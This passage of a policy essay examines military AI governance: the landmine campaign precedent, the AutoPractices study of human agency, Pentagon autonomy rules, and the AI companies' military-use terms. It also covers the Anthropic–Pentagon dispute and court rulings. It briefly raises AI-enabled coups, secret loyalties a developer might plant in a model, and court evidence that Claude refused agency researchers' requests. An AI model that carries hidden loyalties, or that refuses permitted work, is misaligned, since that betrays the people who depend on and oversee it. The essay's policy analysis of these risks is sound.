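The mine campaign also succeeded by becoming simpler. It had one demand, a ban without exceptions, and thousands of visible victims. Margaret Keck and Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that international campaigns do best when they address denial of legal equality, or bodily harm to vulnerable people that can be traced through a short causal chain to whoever is responsible. A coup by machines has no victims yet, and a rule about approval thresholds is hard to put into a slogan.

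The coalition now campaigning for a treaty could oppose armed drones at demonstrations without changing its identity, because these drones threaten both people's bodies and their political rights. Bar associations and veterans' groups could argue separately, in national parliaments, for rules on command. Dividing the arguments this way would lose the treaty campaign fewer votes than putting them all into one message.

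### Doctrine, training and procurement

Armed forces can change their own practice while diplomats disagree. AutoPractices, a research project based at the University of Southern Denmark, collected ideas for how they could do so. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes the project's method. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the researchers surveyed and interviewed specialists in law, military affairs, technology, ethics and civil society, using only open-ended, optional questions. They sorted the answers into themes and discussed a draft at two workshops. By July 2025, the project involved 47 people from every continent except Antarctica.

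The researchers wanted to know how to protect human agency, which they define as the capacity to do all of the following:

- understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in context
- deliberate and decide in time
- act in a way that can change how the system is used

They looked for ways to protect it at nine stages in a system's life, from before development to retirement. The answers fell into eight themes. Three are that AI should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force, that people must be able to intervene, and that users should report problems to developers. The other five are training, political oversight, testing, accountability and risk assessment.

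The project recommends that AI not reduce human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval", and that people at different stages cross-check one another's decisions. The second recommendation comes closest to spreading power. But a single well-informed commander could satisfy the project's definition of agency, as well as most definitions of meaningful human control.

The survey collects expert advice. The researchers chose participants for their knowledge and did not report how many supported each idea, so the results do not show what most specialists think, how common these practices are or whether they work.

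The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most weapons that choose their own targets before development begins. Senior officials must approve the weapons again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. All these officials serve under the same president, and their approval covers a type of weapon rather than each order to use it. Procurement rules could go further by requiring a weapon's software to reject any order that too few people have approved.

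The Pentagon wants legislation to support the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's "acquisition and service-like authorities", according to Defense Daily. This suggests that buying and operating autonomous weapons would involve fewer separate decisions, because an organisation that did both would have less need to persuade another office that the weapons were suitable.

Training can teach people when to refuse orders. Since 1956, German law has excused soldiers who disobey an order that violates human dignity and has forbidden them to obey one that would be a crime. The German armed forces teach these rules as part of a soldier's duties. Drone operators could practise the same judgement with realistic orders, such as one to deploy drones around a court, but this training would not help once a force no longer needs operators.

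### What AI companies permit

The largest AI developers set their own conditions for military customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to all users, and the current version took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). OpenAI published principles for national security work in July. Google's conditions come from its April 2026 contract with the Pentagon, parts of which The Next Web and Tom's Hardware reported.

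| Company | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Limits on the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons development, and no software for targeting, fire control or engagement | No tracking people without consent; no predictive policing | Anthropic may agree other terms with a government if it judges the safeguards adequate |
| OpenAI | No use to direct autonomous weapons; some targeting work allowed | No mass domestic surveillance | OpenAI interprets its principles case by case |
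| Google | Not for use "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Covered by the same sentence | Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help change safety settings on request |

OpenAI's restriction on weapons is narrower than it sounds. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the company's contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons as consistent with its principles. Those principles require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints, but they do not require a human decision on every action. A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits would still be autonomous under the definition states use in Geneva.

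OpenAI's principles address concentrated power more directly than most treaty proposals. They describe it as a danger and rule out using the company's AI to get around elections, oversight or approval requirements. Enforcement may be difficult because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it may have a limited view of sensitive government work.

Google's wording is weaker. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Outsiders also struggle to check what companies have agreed to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

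None of these conditions would have stopped the drones at Zaporizhzhia, which ran on cheap Nvidia computers. Company limits matter more for the large models that analyse intelligence, plan operations and help design weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the US defence department excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them.

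Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more conditional. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable and said the necessary safeguards did not exist. He added that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. This resembles the argument that soldiers are a check on rulers, though he did not mention coups.

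The department held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Common Dreams). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, later complained that Anthropic also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which make up much of defence contractors' work (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

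President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department exclude its products from defence work. The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's speech, and did not require evidence of malice.

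Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Department of Defense says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

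The September ruling could affect any plan for machines that refuse unlawful orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The court accepted that the department's fear that a refusal during operations could lead to deaths was reasonable. The judges did not consider refusals of unlawful orders, but a supplier of law-following AI might worry that the department would exclude it for this feature.

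### Does refusal spread power?

A company that can refuse military work adds a decision-maker outside the chain of command, and it can act before anyone builds the weapon. Its employees can refuse too. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the company's Pentagon agreement. Google confirmed the deal a day later, and several DeepMind scientists and engineers have since resigned over its military work (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*). Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, said Google's salaries let its staff afford to take such positions. That may make them a better check than conscripts, who cannot resign.

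One company's refusal does little to stop a government that has other suppliers. Dennis lists six companies that the Pentagon has cleared to run AI on its classified networks. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular job, the chance that at least one would accept is 98 per cent. If six officers all had to approve an order, and each had the same independent chance of refusing, it would go through less than 2 per cent of the time. Using several suppliers helps protect an army against secret loyalties that a developer might plant in its AI, but it also makes each supplier's refusal less effective.

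If refusal did work, a chief executive could deny a weapon to an elected government. No voter gave him that power, and he could use it for profit or to favour one side in a political crisis. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Anthropic also says that operational decisions belong to the military.

A published condition that applies to every customer gives an executive less power than a right to object to individual missions does. The government knows the condition in advance and can buy elsewhere, whereas a company that switches off its service during a war may decide the outcome. The Anthropic dispute does not fit clearly into either category. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a specific operation, but Steptoe reports evidence before the court that Anthropic had said one potential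 operation would break its terms.

Legislation would leave the decision to elected officials. If Congress banned the use of AI-controlled forces to surround a legislature, a company that refused to help would be obeying the law instead of making policy. OpenAI says it supports laws on the highest-risk military uses. Until such laws exist, company refusals are probably useful because they can cause delay and draw publicity, but they should not be the main safeguard.

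### Evidence that governments respond

Landmines provide the best evidence that a norm can lead governments outside a treaty to adopt much of what the treaty requires, though the norm does not bind them. In 2014 President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea, without joining the treaty that bans them. President Trump cancelled the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored most of it in 2022.

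There is much less evidence that campaigns have restrained autonomous weapons. Campaigners have helped win large majorities at the UN, but there appears to be no well-documented case of a government giving up such a weapon because of their campaigns. Military doctrine changes what officials must do before they buy a weapon, but a later defence secretary can rewrite it without a legislative vote.

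Company limits have had a clearer effect on the wording of contracts than on military conduct. The Pentagon accepted language on autonomous weapons from OpenAI and Google but punished Anthropic for insisting on its own. It also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. When Google signed its agreement, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. If the dispute strengthened that preference, the government will find it easier to ignore the next company's refusal.
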